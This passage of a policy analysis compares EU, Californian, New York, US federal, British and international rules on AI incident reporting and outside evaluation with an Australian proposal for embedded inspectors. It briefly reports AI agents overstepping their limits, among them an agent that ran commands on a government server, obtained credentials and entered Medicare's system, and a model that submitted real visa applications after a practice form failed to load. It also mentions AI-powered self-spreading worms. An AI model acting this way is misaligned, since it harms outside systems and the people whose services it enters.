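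Such companies must test their models, reduce serious risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice from July 2025 sets out the details. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does.

Under the code, independent evaluators test a model before its release unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is reasonable because evaluators are scarce, but it also helps a company that doesn't look very hard. Evaluators can get access to the model's chain of thought and to a version with few safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, far longer than outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

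Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It needs a reason first, such as signs of a serious risk or documents that don't show whether the company is complying. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

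The code sets a deadline for reporting each kind of serious incident, with the shortest deadlines for events that can spread before officials hear about them. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. But the EU does not require an independent investigation after an incident, or routine sharing of what companies learned with other developers. METR and Redwood Research could investigate the attack only because OpenAI invited them.

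### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than US$500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a report on its risks. The report must describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but a company that used none can comply by saying so.

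The law requires large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than US$1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Because this threshold is so high, the summaries could all omit an agent that looks for ways around login pages.

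Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers a loss of control or theft of model weights that injures or kills someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. GovAI notes that California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold. If attacks on that scale don't have to be reported, the law will produce few reports.

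The maximum penalty is US$1 million per violation. A frontier company would probably worry more about the bad publicity.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, defends California's general approach. It argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may be bad, but that waiting leaves people exposed. California therefore lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives officials some ways to check it. The report accepts that the state needs a stronger system of evaluation and better information on serious incidents. Its writers know the law well, though one has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports.

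Gathering evidence before writing stricter rules is sensible, but only if the evidence reaches the government. California currently requires AI companies to publish their safety plans but doesn't require them to disclose most of the incidents that would show whether the plans work.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's law in the companies and incidents it covers, but sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and a higher maximum penalty of US$3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The department has useful experience from examining banks, but the act does not require AI companies to let its staff work on their premises.

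All these laws focus on large developers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to the New York rules, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that open models and AI agents also urgently need independent incident reporting. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The Australian letter leaves the same gap, because an inspector at OpenAI would not see such a worm.

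### The US federal government

In October Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one online. The department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said developers must disclose such incidents immediately and act quickly to remedy any harm. The task force later put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a way for them to do so.

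The task force's demand that companies report incidents "immediately" is stricter than any deadline in the EU or the states. But companies need to know what counts as an incident and what happens if they don't report one, and the task force had decided neither when it made the demand. The day after its first formal meeting, three federal agencies published detailed advice on preparing for and responding to incidents, but companies don't have to follow it.

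The US Congress could make independent safety audits a legal requirement. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, including one that would require advanced AI developers to report incidents and undergo outside audits. None had reached the floor of the House of Representatives, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In early December, Arnold and Amdur (2026) were still urging Congress to act in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*. They want Congress, rather than the states, to take the lead because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. This is a good reason for a national law, but such a law could also replace state rules with weaker ones, which would benefit companies.

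The American proposal closest to the Australian letter is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026). It would place independent examiners inside AI companies, modeled on those at large banks and nuclear plants. It also notes that the Pentagon stations staff in its weapons suppliers' factories to watch the work as it happens.

The framework would give government agencies six months to publish hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. An examiner could then check a company against a public standard instead of the company's own promises. The Australian letter, as reported, contains nothing like this. Six months is ambitious when the technology is changing this quickly, but even a rough scale would give examiners a starting point.

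### Britain

Britain tests frontier models as capably as any government, through its AI Security Institute, but it has no law on frontier AI safety. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the government what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later the AI minister described the summer's incidents to Parliament, including one that the AI Security Institute had reported about itself (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026).

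The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee answered Onwurah's second question on 18 November. It found that voluntary cooperation had made the institute's work possible but did not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagreed about a model's safety. Even if an evaluator has excellent access and concludes that a model is dangerous, the company can release it the next day.

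The committee lists ten gaps, including the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims, mandatory incident reporting, controls on models that companies use internally, and a power to stop a release. It recommends filling them partly with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, similar to the "failure to prevent" offence that Australia is considering. Most leading developers are American or Chinese and outside Britain's jurisdiction, a problem that Australia also faces.

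The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a new regulator in September, after hearing that many British regulators deal with some AI harms but none coordinates the others. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), is mainly about discrimination, privacy and remedies for people harmed by AI systems. The committee also objects that developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot the danger.

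On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of Commons committee chairs, that humans must stay in control of AI. He proposed four principles, including rapid incident reporting and checks by independent experts. In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham described these experts as "potentially embedded within the AI labs", which is very close to what Australia's committee had recommended.

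Burnham's remark about embedding independent experts is far from a policy, however. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office's official summary of his remarks, says independent experts can check developers but omits the words about embedding them. Burnham's *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026) went out the same day. He plans to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. For now, he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation, which they can decline.

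Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked Burnham whether companies would accept his principles, given that Anthropic had just redacted much of METR's evidence. Burnham said he had been speaking to the companies directly, and that some people in the industry thought governments needed to intervene. That is encouraging, but people who favour intervention in general may still object when an inspector asks to read a specific file.

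Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill applies to essential services, data centres and IT providers, so the duty generally falls on the organisation that suffers the attack. The government has promised only to review whether the bill should cover its own services.

### Two international declarations

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the *Paris Call*. Participants agreed that "tangible and immediate results" were urgent in areas including incident reporting and verification, according to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The commitments in the full text, given in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), are softer. Developers promise to support evaluation by qualified outsiders where this is appropriate and proportionate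 to the risk, and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that now allows very little outside evaluation could keep that promise without changing anything.

The signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information about incidents and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help, but they set no deadline. The declaration's most concrete commitment is that developers will build ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, which seems fair.

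Australia did not sign the Paris Call. Government.nl lists nine governments as signatories (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists only six countries but ten companies, adding Sakana AI of Japan. Neither source lists Australia. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign either, although the US treasury secretary joined the discussions.

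Australia's absence means little, because Albanese had already signed the stronger joint statement of 22 September. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission supported the statement, which calls for mandatory testing before release and assessment by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that it also asks governments to share reports of serious incidents. Britain, France, Japan, the United States and China did not sign. The statement is not binding, but it publicly commits Albanese to the principle behind his committee's letter. It also mentions AI systems that had gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and Albanese's office had known for about three days that Medicare's system was one of those accessed.

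### The rules side by side

The table compares the main rules and proposals with the Australian letter.

| Rule and status | Which companies? | Outside checking | Access | Incident deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (binding) and code (voluntary) | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | Evaluators before release under the code, with exceptions; the Commission can appoint experts | Can include chain of thought, versions with few safeguards and source code | 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
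| California, SB 53 (in force) | Main duties: over 10²⁶ calculations and US$500 million revenue | Not required; companies disclose whether they used it | No right for outsiders | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | US$1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Similar to California | Not required | No right for outsiders | 72 hours | US$1 million, then US$3 million for repeat violations |
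| US federal (task force demand) | AI developers | Voluntary | By agreement | "Immediately" | None set |
| Britain (principles and committee proposals) | Frontier developers | Voluntary; Burnham suggests embedded experts | By agreement | None for AI developers | None |
| Paris Call (declaration) | Companies that signed | "Where appropriate" | Not specified | None | None |
| Australian letter (advice) | "Leading AI companies" | Independent experts inside companies | Not specified in press reports | Not specified in press reports | Not specified in press reports |

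Australian businesses have asked for rules that match an international approach, but no single approach exists yet, so Australia will have to choose which jurisdiction to follow. The EU and California both use training compute to decide which models their safety rules cover, but their thresholds differ by a factor of ten. Their lists of incidents that companies must report also differ.

### Would these rules have sped up the Medicare warning?

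OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. In the next table, each deadline runs from 12 August, on the assumption that the rule applied. The deadline could have begun earlier if OpenAI knew about the incident before then.

| Rule | Report due | Time saved | Would it have covered the incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US task force, "immediately" | 12 August | 29 days | Perhaps, but the task force made its demand in October |
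| New York, 72 hours | 15 August | 26 days | Almost certainly not, and not yet in force |
| EU code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | 24 days | Doubtful |
| California, 15 days | 27 August | 14 days | Almost certainly not |

The deadlines apply only to incidents that meet each law's definition. The Medicare incident falls outside California's because nobody died or was injured and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. New York's definition is similar. The intrusion at Hugging Face did not qualify, so a smaller one is unlikely to.

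It is less clear how the EU's rules would apply. An agent that runs commands on a government server and obtains credentials has breached the server's security, but a lawyer could reasonably argue that the breach wasn't serious because the data was mostly statistics. The AI Act also generally covers models that a company has put on the EU market, and this one was experimental and internal. However, the code asks companies to manage risks before release, so the rules might still apply. OpenAI's decision to notify the EU about the Hugging Face incident suggests that it might have reported the Medicare incident too.

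Even then, it would have reported to the European Union. Under the other rules, the report would have gone to California, New York or the US federal government, and none of them requires a company to tell the foreign government whose website its agent entered. Australia would have relied on someone else to pass the report on. The September statement asks governments to pass on such reports, but it sets no procedure.

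A duty on the victim to report, as in the British cyber bill, would have saved much less time. If Services Australia had been required to report within 24 hours of its staff reading OpenAI's email, the Signals Directorate would have known by 12 September, three days sooner than it did. The duty would not have shortened the months before the email.

None of these rules would have helped before OpenAI recorded the incident, either. GovAI recommends changes that fit the Medicare case better than a shorter deadline would. It recommends that reporting rules cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and that serious ones be independently investigated. It also recommends that companies preserve specified data and be able to trace an action to the agent responsible, because an investigator who starts three months after an agent visited a website will need both.

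### Where the Australian letter goes further

The committee's proposal differs from existing rules mainly in basing experts inside AI companies and in whom those experts answer to. In Europe, a company usually finds its own evaluators, and the Commission sends experts when it already has a question. An expert based at the company could notice things the Commission wouldn't know to ask about.

The experts would also report safety findings, whereas in California reporting starts only after an injury or something close to a catastrophe. An Australian expert could have reported the Medicare entry without proving that it was "critical", and the government would have heard about it directly instead of through another country's regulator.

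The letter, as reported, is vaguer on nearly everything else, including access, deadlines and penalties. A company can calculate whether it meets the EU's or California's thresholds, but not whether it is "leading". The comparison is a little unfair, because the EU spent more than three years on its act and then most of another year on the code.

Australia could adopt many of the missing details from other governments. The EU's description of access would suit resident experts as well as visiting ones, and Australian operators of critical infrastructure already know a 72-hour reporting deadline like New York's. Australia should not adopt the American definition of an incident, which would have excluded the case that prompted the letter.

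There is also an argument for leaving the inspections to Europe. The European Commission has legal powers, a market of about 450 million people and fines large enough to matter to companies, and its experts would be examining the same models. A small country could save money by asking for their findings. This would work reasonably well for a model's general abilities, which are the same everywhere, but less well for establishing what an agent did to a particular Australian website one morning in June.
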